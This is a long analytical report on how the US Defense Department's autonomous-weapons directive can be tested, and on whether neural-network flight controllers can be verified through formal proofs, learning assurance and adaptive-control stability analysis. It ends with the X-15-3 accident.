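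The rate of unintended engagements depends heavily on what is in the area. Suppose a drone attacks every vehicle that its software identifies as a missile launcher. The software recognises a share *d* of the launchers and mistakes a share *f* of the lorries for launchers. With *M* launchers and *L* lorries in the area, the expected share of attacks that hit lorries is roughly

*fL* / (*dM* + *fL*)

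Suppose a weapon attacks 95% of the launchers in an area (*d*) and 1% of the lorries (*f*). With 10 launchers and 90 lorries, about 9% of the attacks hit lorries. With 10 launchers and 990 lorries, about 51% do. The software is the same in both areas, so a usable requirement has to specify the area as well as the rate.

The directive also calls for confidence that the weapon will work against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. This is harder than adding difficult cases to a test, because the enemy chooses which cases occur. If condition *i* occurs with frequency *qᵢ* and causes an error with probability *pᵢ*, the overall error rate is

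*q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + …

Suppose a certain pattern on a lorry's roof always makes the software classify the lorry as a launcher. If one test lorry in 1,000 has the pattern, it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the measured error rate. But an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every lorry to draw missiles away from the real launchers, and the error rate for lorries then approaches 100%. Testers therefore need a team that searches for such weaknesses. If the team finds none, that is only limited evidence that none exist, because the enemy may search for longer.

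Other requirements concern the people who use the weapon. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily. It must show which actions the operator and the system will each perform, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The underlying technology and data sources must be transparent to "relevant personnel", who must also be able to audit and explain them.

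None of these demands has a numerical threshold in the directive. An under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the text gives no values. Testers could still measure quite a lot:

| Demand | What testers could measure | What the number would not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate human judgement | Time and information available to the person who decides | How much judgement is appropriate |
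| Performance against an adaptive enemy | Error rate when an opposing team tries to fool the weapon | Whether the real enemy will be more inventive |
| Engagements within set limits | Time and place of every attack | Whether the commander chose sensible limits |
| Few unintended engagements, with limited consequences | Wrong targets per 100 attacks in a stated area, and the harm from each | What rate and harm are acceptable |
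| Understandable interface | Share of trained operators who correctly predict the next action or stop it in time | What share is enough |

Time and place are the easiest to turn into a pass-or-fail test, because the commander supplies the numbers.

The directive requires developmental and operational tests of AI, including tests of whether engineers can reprogram it rapidly, but it sets no specific protocols for them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* correctly reports the lack of protocols, but goes too far in saying that the directive does not cover the use of AI. The White House memorandum ordered standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, though only for internal review before any publication.

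A requirement without a metric is also easier to neglect. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a non-binding 2021 memo. But the directive separately requires monitoring for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so any weapon among those three projects will need arrangements for monitoring before it is fielded.

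### Senior review and its exemptions

The Department of Defense requires two approvals for most autonomous weapons. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering review the design with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that it allows appropriate human judgement, accounts for risks to non-targets and has a realistic test plan. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research and engineering under secretary's place on the review. The reviewers look for completed tests, a finished legal review, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

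"Fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A prototype may therefore select its own targets on a range before the second review, if the other authorities allow the test.

Four kinds of weapon system don't need the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous systems with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised systems that defend crewed platforms or installations against sudden or massed attacks.
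- Operator-supervised systems that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles on operations.
- Autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

The last three exemptions cover only force against materiel (equipment). An uncrewed jet that shot down missiles aimed at the crewed fighter beside it would probably be exempt, as long as an operator could stop it. The same jet would need the full review before it could hunt for radars in an approved area. Exempt systems must still meet the directive's other requirements, including those on testing and interfaces.

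In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. A legislative provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including the reason and expected duration.

### Does "appropriate" constrain anything?

Critics of the directive focus on its requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) argues that the 2023 revision missed a chance to clarify this wording, which it kept from the 2012 version. The Arms Control Association also notes that the new text still does not explain the phrase. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic adds that the directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

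In ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), a Pentagon official calls the revision "a clarification, not a major change". Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the new flowchart and working group would help programmes through the process without placing major new limits on what they could develop.

The US government defended the vague word at United Nations talks in 2018, arguing that no fixed level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation. This argument is reasonable. An operator might approve 30 targets an hour after glancing at each for two seconds, while a commander might study an empty stretch of sea and authorise attacks on any warship there for 20 minutes. The commander may well exercise more judgement despite approving no individual target, but a rule that required a human to approve every shot would allow only the operator's method.

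But a tester cannot use a word flexible enough to cover both cases to fail either one. The critics are right that "appropriate" constrains very little by itself. Most of the constraint comes from the requirements around it, such as the limits on time and area and the two senior reviews. It is hard for outsiders to judge how strict the reviews are, because the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the process for any particular weapon.

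The Pentagon's public assurances also describe more human control than its directive requires. According to NDTV, an official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, and it sets out how to get approval for a weapon without one, so the Pentagon could change its practice without breaking the 2023 rules. The targeting doctrine from April says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

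In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), Britain's Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", whereas the American directive prohibits no category of autonomous weapon outright. But the British policy allows that involvement to consist of setting a weapon's operating limits in advance, without supervising it in real time, so both governments could permit a drone that selects targets inside a carefully chosen area. "Context-appropriate" has no numerical threshold either, so a British tester would have much the same difficulty as an American one.

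### Which demands opacity makes hard to meet

Some of the demands are no harder to meet with a neural network than with conventional software. A simple separate program can cancel any attack outside the time and area limits, however the network selected its target. A stop button also works without anyone understanding the network.

Explainability is much harder, but the difficulty depends on who the "relevant personnel" are and what they must explain. A network could pass if engineers need only describe its training data and methods, but few networks could if an operator must be able to say why the drone chose a particular vehicle. The display may show 97% confidence that the vehicle is a launcher without showing whether the network responded to the launcher's shape or to the shadow beside it.

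Human judgement is also harder to exercise when the drone uses a neural network, because a commander who approves an area needs to foresee what the drone will attack there. The commander's staff can work out from written rules how the drone would treat an unusual case, such as a crane lorry with its boom raised, but with a network they have to find a test that resembles the case or run a new one.

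A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones and take the weapon outside the scope of that approval. A retrained network may run the same code with different weights, and the reviewers would have to decide whether that counts as a substantially different algorithm.

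## Opacity and whether a trained network can be verified

People call neural networks opaque for at least three reasons. They can't say what any one weight is for, or explain a single decision, such as why the aircraft turned left instead of right. They also can't predict what the network will do in a state that the testers never tried, and only this third problem is a safety failure in itself.

Avionics systems commonly contain more numbers than a person can read. Engineers first built ACAS Xu, a system that tells uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, around a large lookup table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the table's size as more than 2 gigabytes. At four bytes per entry, that is about 500 million numbers, which, like a trained network's weights, are too many for a person to read.

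Being unable to explain a system's actions matters mostly after something has gone wrong. Fisher and colleagues point out that certification sometimes depends on why a system acted, and give the example of a speeding car, which may have the wrong limit stored or may be avoiding an accident. Likewise, an aircraft that passes too close to its leader may have had a bad position measurement or may have been avoiding something else, and engineers need to know which before they can fix the problem. But an aircraft that always keeps its distance is safe even if nobody can explain its turns, and being able to explain them would not by itself prevent a crash.

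Alves and colleagues warn that treating learned modules as black boxes makes both formal verification and diagnosis difficult. Engineers could predict more of a network's behavior if they could read its weights the way they read code, but approval depends on whether they can predict enough of it without doing so.

### The argument for restriction

The argument that opacity should keep networks out of critical jobs goes roughly like this:

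1. To approve a controller whose failure would be catastrophic, an authority needs evidence that covers the whole flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres in which the aircraft may fly.
2. For ordinary software, much of that evidence comes from tracing code to requirements.
3. The weights of a network don't trace to individual requirements.
4. Testing alone can't show that failures are rare enough.
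5. So an authority can't approve a network for such a job unless something else guards against its failures.

Authorities want evidence over the whole envelope, but they accept evidence with gaps, such as stability margins at only selected speeds and altitudes. These gaps are a bigger worry with a network than with a table of gains. The developer can also reduce the evidence needed by asking for approval in only part of the envelope.

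Tracing deserves less weight than it gets in this argument. A trace shows that somebody meant a line of code to be there, but the line may still be wrong. Tracing also fails in some conventional software, at much the same point as in a network. The developers of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, computed its alerting logic by solving an optimisation problem that weighs the risk of a mid-air collision against unnecessary alerts. No single entry in the resulting table traces to a requirement. Engineers can trace the programs that generate the table and look up its entries, but they could equally trace the programs that train a network and run it.

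A computer can check every entry in a table because the number of entries is finite. A network is harder to check because it gives an output for every combination of inputs, including those between any two test points.

The claim about testing is well supported. Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification work tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the same calculation as for flight hours, that many encounters without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above two per million encounters, and only for encounters like the simulated ones.

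The conclusion depends on the unstated premise that tracing and testing are the only kinds of evidence available. A mathematical proof about the network's outputs would be another kind. It would show that the network as a whole meets a requirement, so it wouldn't matter that no weight traces to that requirement.

### How a proof about a network works

Formal verification proves that a statement holds for every input in some region, including inputs that nobody has tried. Most of the work concerns networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it is not. Two such units are enough to compute |x|, the size of a number without its sign:

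h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose *x* is an aircraft's sideways deviation from its path, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and *y* is the strength of the correction. The requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method calculates the range of each unit's output from the range of its input. If *x* is between −1 and 1, each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so *y* is between 0 and 2. This is correct, but it doesn't show that *y* stays within the limit, because 2 is above it. The range is too wide because the method ignores the fact that one of the units is always zero.

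Splitting the problem at *x* = 0 fixes this. When *x* is positive or zero, h₂ is zero and *y* equals *x*, so *y* is between 0 and 1. When *x* is negative, h₁ is zero and *y* equals −*x*, so *y* is again between 0 and 1. The two cases cover every input, so the requirement holds.

Verifying a network is hard because of the number of cases to check. Each unit is either on or off, so a network with *n* units can require up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units, the limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that, apart from this switching, a network is just linear arithmetic, which standard methods handle easily.

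Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, a single unit can compute whether at least one of them is 1:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

With enough of these units, a network can encode any puzzle of the type called 3-SAT. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which nobody knows how to do. But flight controllers aren't designed to be hard to verify, so the worst case may not show how hard it is to check the networks engineers care about.

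### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

The developers of ACAS Xu worried about the size of its table because certified avionics hardware has limited memory. They tried replacing it with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. The software picks a network based on the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. That network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The software then selects the advisory with the lowest score.

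The verification program Reluplex delays splitting units into their on and off cases. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of finding values that satisfy a set of linear constraints, by allowing a unit's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent. It repairs these inconsistencies one by one, and splits a unit only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the ranges of the units' possible values, which can show that a unit is always on or always off. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units was enough to determine whether the rest were on or off.

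They first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with a four-hour limit per question. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one, while the best of the other solvers answered three.

They then checked ten properties. For each one, the program searches for an input that violates the property, and if the search ends without finding one, the property holds. These are seven of the ten:

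| Property | Networks | Result | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Held for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar encounter: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Held for all | 11 hours |
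| Intruder near and approaching from the left: the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Held | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |

The other three properties, each checked on a single network, also held. The slowest of these checks took 50 hours, and all the finished checks together took about ten days of computing.

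The researchers judged the 35 failures harmless and concluded that the requirement was wrong, not the networks. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so once they have advised a turn, they may keep doing so even when the intruder is far away. Finding a faulty requirement is a normal part of validation, though the conclusion may look convenient, and the check did lead someone to consider the case. The failure in the last row was a real fault. The network disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it.

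The proofs don't carry over to a retrained network, but engineers can run them again on the new weights. That takes ten days of computing, while building a new test record might take years of flying. This may be the most practical advantage of proofs for software that changes often.

Katz and colleagues proved properties of the advice, which is narrower than proving that the aircraft will not collide. Their proofs do not cover what happens when an aircraft follows the advice, and they suggest combining their method with an earlier analysis of the table to cover that as well. The ten properties also do not describe everything that a collision-avoidance system should do.

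Sensor errors are another gap. For five chosen encounters, Katz and colleagues checked whether shifting each input by up to a fixed amount could change the advice. In one encounter, no shift of up to 0.025 changed the advice, but some shift within 0.05 did. Each check covered one encounter and one size of shift, and the slowest took four hours. They could prove a similar guarantee for all encounters at once only on small networks.

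### What the tools can handle now

Researchers measure progress in verification through an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams worked on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. The problems still include the ACAS Xu networks, but each check is now limited to 116 seconds, while the original checks took from seconds to days.

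The winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a violation in the other 1,182 it solved. As in the |x| example, it carries bounds through the network and then splits where the bounds are too loose. Its bounds are much tighter than simple ranges, and it works on many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

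A success rate of 94% sounds as if the problem is nearly solved. It looks less impressive beside the size of the regions that the proofs cover:

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | What the tool has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small drone | 275 | 6 | The drone settles, from any state in a chosen region |
| Safety certificates for nine control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The system stays safe, for every state in a bounded space |
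| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is right in a stated type of encounter |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Mostly that the estimate behaves sensibly near recorded data |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | Small changes to a particular photograph don't change its label |

The 138-million-parameter network is ten thousand times the size of an ACAS Xu network, but each proof about it covers only small changes to one photograph. For a flight controller, an authority would want proofs over the whole state space, and the networks verified that way have a few thousand parameters at most. A network that flies a jet from 20 inputs probably lies beyond the second row of the table, though a proof about part of its flight envelope might be feasible.

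Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then tends to perform worse. One image classifier in the 2026 competition labelled 84% of its test images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 66% that small changes to the image would not change the label. For a similar classifier trained to withstand larger changes, the figures were 57% and 35%. α,β-CROWN still failed to finish about 5% of 60,000 checks on these specially trained networks within the 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

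Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the tool that came fourth in the competition and one from the winner. The tool in second place, Vibecheck, had none, although its two developers had produced it in two months, largely by having an AI model write the code. An authority could hardly accept a safety proof from such a tool just because it made no errors in one competition. A better solution, which the organisers name as a long-term goal, is for each tool to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it, and only that program needs to be trustworthy.

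Rounding causes a subtler problem, because most proofs treat the network as exact mathematics while the aircraft's computer rounds every result. The organisers found that, for inputs very close to a limit, whether a violation counts as real can depend on the version of the software that runs the network. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic in 2017, so it could not guarantee its answers. Engineers can partly avoid the rounding problem by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need.

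Camera inputs raise a different difficulty, because a proof needs an explicit requirement. For ACAS Xu, "intruder directly ahead" is a range of distances and angles, but for a network that finds a refuelling drogue in an image, nobody can state which combinations of pixels show a drogue. Alves and colleagues suggest that developers arguably use machine learning mainly because they can't express the desired behaviour as explainable logic.

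One problem set in the competition avoids this problem by adding a second network. The controller uses camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft, and the second network generates the image the camera would see from a given position and heading. The combined network has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for changes in the surroundings, so engineers can write requirements in terms of those inputs. The proof then depends on how accurate the generated images are, and it doesn't cover a wet taxiway, for example, if the second network never learned to generate one.

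### Proofs about the whole loop

When a network runs in a control loop, each command affects its next input, so a proof about single commands isn't enough. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes such networks as an important safety-critical use of verification, with their own category in another annual competition.

One approach computes a set containing every state the aircraft could be in after one time step, then after two, and so on. To avoid missing a possible state, the method makes each set a little too large, and the excess compounds. If every step made the set 10% wider than it should be, after 50 steps it would be more than 100 times too wide, and the verifier would report collisions that could never happen.

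Another approach avoids following the aircraft step by step. Engineers look for a Lyapunov function *V*, which is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If they can prove that

V(next state) < V(present state)

for every state with *V* below some value *c*, apart from the desired state itself, then an aircraft that starts in that region never leaves it. This is the kind of proof that the drone in the table needs. But to make it manageable, the designers of the problem replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so a successful proof is about the imitation.

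The aircraft's model can be harder to analyze than the network. *Closing the Loop* (2026) verified several small controllers together with models of the vehicles they steer, and most of the overestimation came from the vehicle models. In one test, a controller with 500 units steered a simple vehicle, and the first calculation left the on or off state of only seven units in doubt. Splitting those units into separate on and off cases didn't help. Separate experiments with image-based controllers took 120 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

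This finding weakens the argument from opacity. If the vehicle model causes most of the difficulty, replacing a small network with a conventional nonlinear controller would leave most of that difficulty in place. The finding may not apply to large networks, though, and engineers who have no trustworthy model of the vehicle have little on which to base a proof. Emami and colleagues note that when networks are designed without such a model, engineers have often been unable to give a solid mathematical basis for closed-loop stability. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the remaining problems as scale, the narrow range of properties that tools can express and, for reinforcement learning, the need to describe the training environment both correctly and usefully.

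The argument for restriction therefore still holds, but more narrowly than its supporters usually claim. It is weak when a small frozen network has few inputs, the aircraft is well modeled, and engineers can write the requirements as inequalities, because proofs can then supply much of the evidence that tracing would have. The argument is still strong for a large network that works from camera images, and for learned tactics, where the vehicle model would also have to cover the enemy's behavior.

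### Learning assurance

Civil aviation authorities have been developing learning assurance for properties that nobody can write down or prove. Under this approach, developers provide evidence about the data, the training and the network's generalisation, meaning how well it performs on cases outside the training data. The basic difficulty, as *DeepSafe* (2017) states, is that developers train and test a network on finite sets of examples and then expect it to behave well on new ones.

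To show that the data are adequate, developers first list the conditions in which the network will work. For the drogue-finding network, these might be four kinds of light, five distances, three levels of turbulence and six types of tanker, which makes 360 combinations. Even a set of a hundred thousand pictures might include none for 20 of these combinations, and the network would then have learned nothing directly about them. Developers also have to keep the test data separate from the training data. Successive frames from one flight are nearly identical, so if some are used for training and others for testing, the network will score well by memorizing them.

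The training evidence includes a record of the data, settings and software versions that is complete enough for another team to repeat the training. Developers must also check the network again after installing it, because they often compress it to fit the aircraft's computer, which slightly changes the function it computes.

Generalisation is the hardest part to demonstrate. If the network finds the drogue in all of 30,000 independent test pictures, the developers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 10,000, as long as the pictures in service resemble the test pictures. But with a camera that takes 20 pictures a second, a miss rate of one in 10,000 would mean an average of one miss every eight minutes or so. Missing the drogue in one picture may not matter if the software combines several, but misses tend to come in runs because the glare that spoiled one picture is still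 there in the next.

Formal proofs can contribute to this evidence. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2023 report on the subject by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. Collins also supplied the competition's networks for estimating a component's remaining life. One required property is that the estimate moves in the right direction when an input changes. For example, a worse sensor reading must not increase the estimated life of a bearing.

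Neither of the two main sets of rules for machine learning in aviation was final at the start of 2026. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE had been working since 2019 on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft. EASA had issued guidance in 2024 and formally proposed rules in November 2025, with comments open until February 2026. EASA has no authority over military aircraft, but military authorities could adopt the finished rules, as their contractors already use the civil software standard DO-178C.

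EASA's 2024 guidance covers networks that learn from collected data and are frozen before approval. It defers reinforcement learning, the method behind many learned manoeuvres and tactics. The delay is reasonable because a program that learns by trial and error in a simulator leaves no fixed set of examples to inspect. The evidence would have to cover the simulator and the reward instead, and what counts as complete is much less clear for a simulator than for a set of pictures.

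Careful handling of data doesn't measure the rate of failure, but neither does a code review. The more serious objection to learning assurance is that it has no service record yet. Authorities have decades of records for software built under DO-178C and its predecessors, which give them some reason to believe that the process works. Learning assurance can acquire such a record only if authorities first approve some networks for jobs where a failure would do limited harm.

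### What explanations add

Explanation methods are meant to show why a network gave a particular output. Some highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output, while others fit a simple model, such as a linear one, to the network's behaviour around one input.

The |x| network shows how such an explanation can be correct and still mislead. A straight line fitted near *x* = 0.5 shows the output rising one for one with *x*, and a line fitted near *x* = −0.5 shows it falling one for one. Both are correct, but neither reveals the opposite slope on the other side of zero. The best-fitting straight line over the whole range from −1 to 1 is flat, at *y* = 0.5, which suggests that *x* has no effect on the output, even though the output depends only on *x*.

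Explanations are still useful for finding faults. If the highlighted part of the picture is the tanker's wing instead of the drogue, engineers know to test the network behind a tanker with a different wing. Explanations also help people interpret a failure that a verifier has found. Katz and colleagues could accept the 35 failures only because they knew about the networks' bias towards repeating their previous advice. Accident investigators would also much prefer an uncertain explanation to none.

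An explanation of one decision can't establish what the aircraft will never do, because that is a claim about every state it could reach. A plausible explanation may also persuade people more than it should. A reviewer who sees the drogue highlighted in 1,000 pictures has good reason to think that the network uses the right part of the image in those pictures, but must still find out how it performs when the sun is behind the tanker.

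## Controllers that keep learning in flight

A proof about a frozen network depends on a model of the aircraft, and battle damage can suddenly make that model wrong. NASA created a mild version of this problem for its test pilots by locking one stabilator on a modified F-15, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the control in pitch and roll. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports that a pitch command then produced half the expected pitching moment, and the aircraft rolled faster than it pitched.

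An online-adaptive controller can measure the unexpected roll and learn to cancel it, even if nobody foresaw the damage. It can also correct for a model that was wrong before takeoff. The alternative is to store a separate control law for each failure on a list, but no list can include every way a wing might be damaged.

Controllers that keep learning in flight are the hardest to approve because each change to their weights weakens the earlier evidence, much as retraining does. That evidence includes stability margins, which describe a loop with fixed settings. Dydek's 2007 MIT thesis, *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, addresses margins that would hold for an adaptive controller.

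### A network on top of dynamic inversion

The F-15's controller started from a reference model, a simple equation for how a well-behaved aircraft would respond to the pilot's stick. Dynamic inversion then used a linear model of the real aircraft, ẋ = *A*x + *B*u, to calculate the surface deflections that should produce the desired acceleration ẋ_c:

u = *B*⁻¹(ẋ_c − *A*x)

*A* covers the aircraft's own motion and *B* the effect of its surfaces, so a bent wing changes *A* and a jammed stabilator changes *B*. If the computer keeps using the old values, the aircraft no longer follows the reference model. An ordinary feedback term, based on the error, its running total and its rate of change, removes part of the difference. The neural network adds a further correction:

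U_ad = WᵀB_a

Here B_a is a list of inputs, such as the angle of attack and the roll command, and W is a list of weights. The network multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. The engineers left out products of inputs to limit the number of weights, so this is about as simple as a neural network can be. The pitch, roll and yaw networks had only 23 weights in total.

Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, give the law that changes the weights during flight:

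Ẇ = −G(Z·B_a + L·|Z|·W)

The controller calculates the learning signal Z from the error, and G sets the speed of learning. The first term changes a weight whenever its input and an error occur together. For example, if the aircraft rolls right every time the pilot pulls back, the weight that links the pitch command to the roll correction changes until the correction cancels the roll. The second term pulls each weight towards zero, more strongly when the error is large, which limits how far the weights can grow.

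### What a Lyapunov proof guarantees

Designers usually justify such a law with a Lyapunov function, which here has to include the weights as well as the aircraft's motion. The simplest case has one error *e*, one input *b* and one weight *w*, whose ideal value is *w*\*:

e′ = −a·e + (w\* − w)·b

w′ = γ·e·b

Feedback shrinks the error at a rate *a*, while the gap between the ideal weight and the present one keeps disturbing the aircraft. γ is the speed of learning. Now let

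V = ½e² + (w\* − w)² / (2γ)

In the rate of change of V, the two terms that contain the weight gap cancel, which leaves

V′ = −a·e²

This is never positive, so V never rises, and neither the error nor the weight gap can exceed a limit set by V's starting value. With a starting error of 0, a starting weight gap of 3 and γ = 1, V starts at 4.5 and the error can never exceed 3. Raising γ to 9 lowers the error limit to 1.

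The formula therefore encourages designers to make the controller learn quickly. But Emami and colleagues warn that fast learning in a real aircraft can drive the control surfaces to their limits and excite motions that the model leaves out.

The proof guarantees only that the errors stay within some bound, which may be too large to be safe. With a bound of 30 metres, an aircraft flying 20 metres from a tanker could still hit it. The proof also doesn't show that the weight ever reaches its ideal value. Learning stops once the error is zero, even if the weight is right only for the present manoeuvre.

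The proof also assumes that some fixed weight can cancel the effect of the damage and that the sensors measure every relevant state. The surfaces must move as far as the controller commands, the commands must act without delay, and nothing else may disturb the aircraft. Emami and colleagues point out that a basic proof assumes the unknown effects depend only on the aircraft's state, which isn't true of a gust.

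If a gust adds a disturbance of up to D to e′, V′ can be as large as −a·e² + D·|e|, which is positive whenever the error is smaller than D/a. The weight can therefore drift while the error is small and the flight looks normal. More elaborate proofs allow for disturbances, actuator limits or missing measurements, but whoever writes the proof has to know which of these to include.

### How a gain drifts past its limit

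Delay is easy to leave out of a proof, and a very small example shows the harm it can do. A controller reduces a deviation *x*, but its corrections arrive *d* seconds late:

x′(t) = −k·x(t − d)

The gain *k* is the strength of the correction. Without the delay, any positive gain is stable. With it, there is a gain at which *x* oscillates forever without growing or shrinking. Substituting x = sin ωt shows that this happens when ω = k and ωd = π/2, so the loop is stable only if

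k·d < π/2

For a delay of 0.1 seconds, *k* must stay below 15.7 per second.

Now let the gain adapt by the rule

k′ = g·e²

where *e* is the measured error. Without the delay, this rule has a Lyapunov proof much like the one above. But e² is never negative, so the gain can only rise. The measured error also includes sensor noise, which no correction can remove. If g is 1 and the error has a root mean square of 0.5, the gain rises by 0.25 per second. Starting from 2, it passes 15.7 after about 55 seconds. From then on the oscillation grows, which increases the error and makes the gain rise even faster.

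A tester who flew only 30-second manoeuvres would never see this. The gain would be 9.5 at the end of each manoeuvre, and the tracking would probably look good.

One remedy is a dead zone, which stops the learning while the error is below a threshold. If the noise never exceeds 0.8 and the threshold is 1, the gain stays at 2. But the controller also learns nothing from real errors smaller than 1, and larger errors still raise the gain.

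Another remedy is weight decay, which makes the controller slowly forget:

k′ = g·e² − c·k

With c at 0.05 per second, the gain levels off at 5, well below the limit, but this protection depends on the size of the error. If the root mean square error doubles to 1, the gain rises toward 20 and passes 15.7 after about 29 seconds. If the error vanishes, the gain halves every 14 seconds, so the controller loses what it has learned about damage that is still there.

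Capping the gain is more reliable. A cap of 10 keeps this loop stable whatever the error does, if the delay is 0.1 seconds. If the delay is 0.2 seconds, the stability limit falls to 7.9 and the cap is too high.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. It could climb above 100 kilometres, where the air is too thin for control surfaces to work, and return to dense air a few minutes later. Two of the three aircraft had conventional systems with fixed gains. The third, the X-15-3, had the MH-96, an adaptive controller made by Minneapolis-Honeywell. The MH-96 adapted only by changing a gain for each axis in flight, and it contained no neural network.

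The X-15's adaptive controller, described in NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), increased its gain until the control loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. The aircraft therefore responded nearly the same way across very different flight conditions, and the designers didn't need accurate aerodynamic data in advance. Handling improved most during re-entry.

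But this method deliberately kept the controller close to its stability limit. NASA found that pilot commands and stray signals could reduce the gain at bad moments. The gain could also rise above its critical value, and then lost motion in the mechanical parts and saturation in the electrical parts made the aircraft's motions diverge.

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the 65th flight of the X-15-3, flown by Major Michael Adams on 15 November 1967. One minute after launch, arcing from an experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on and the aircraft slowly drifted in yaw, but the ground controller kept telling Adams that he was in good shape. Almost four minutes after launch, Adams reported a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control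 at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5.

After three turns, the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces from one limit to the other at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from these oscillations destroyed the aircraft, but they place the main causes earlier. Managers hadn't required environmental tests of the experiment, and neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted Adams that he might have control problems. They list the controller's known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain as a contributing factor. They think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillations if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, but he was already extremely busy.

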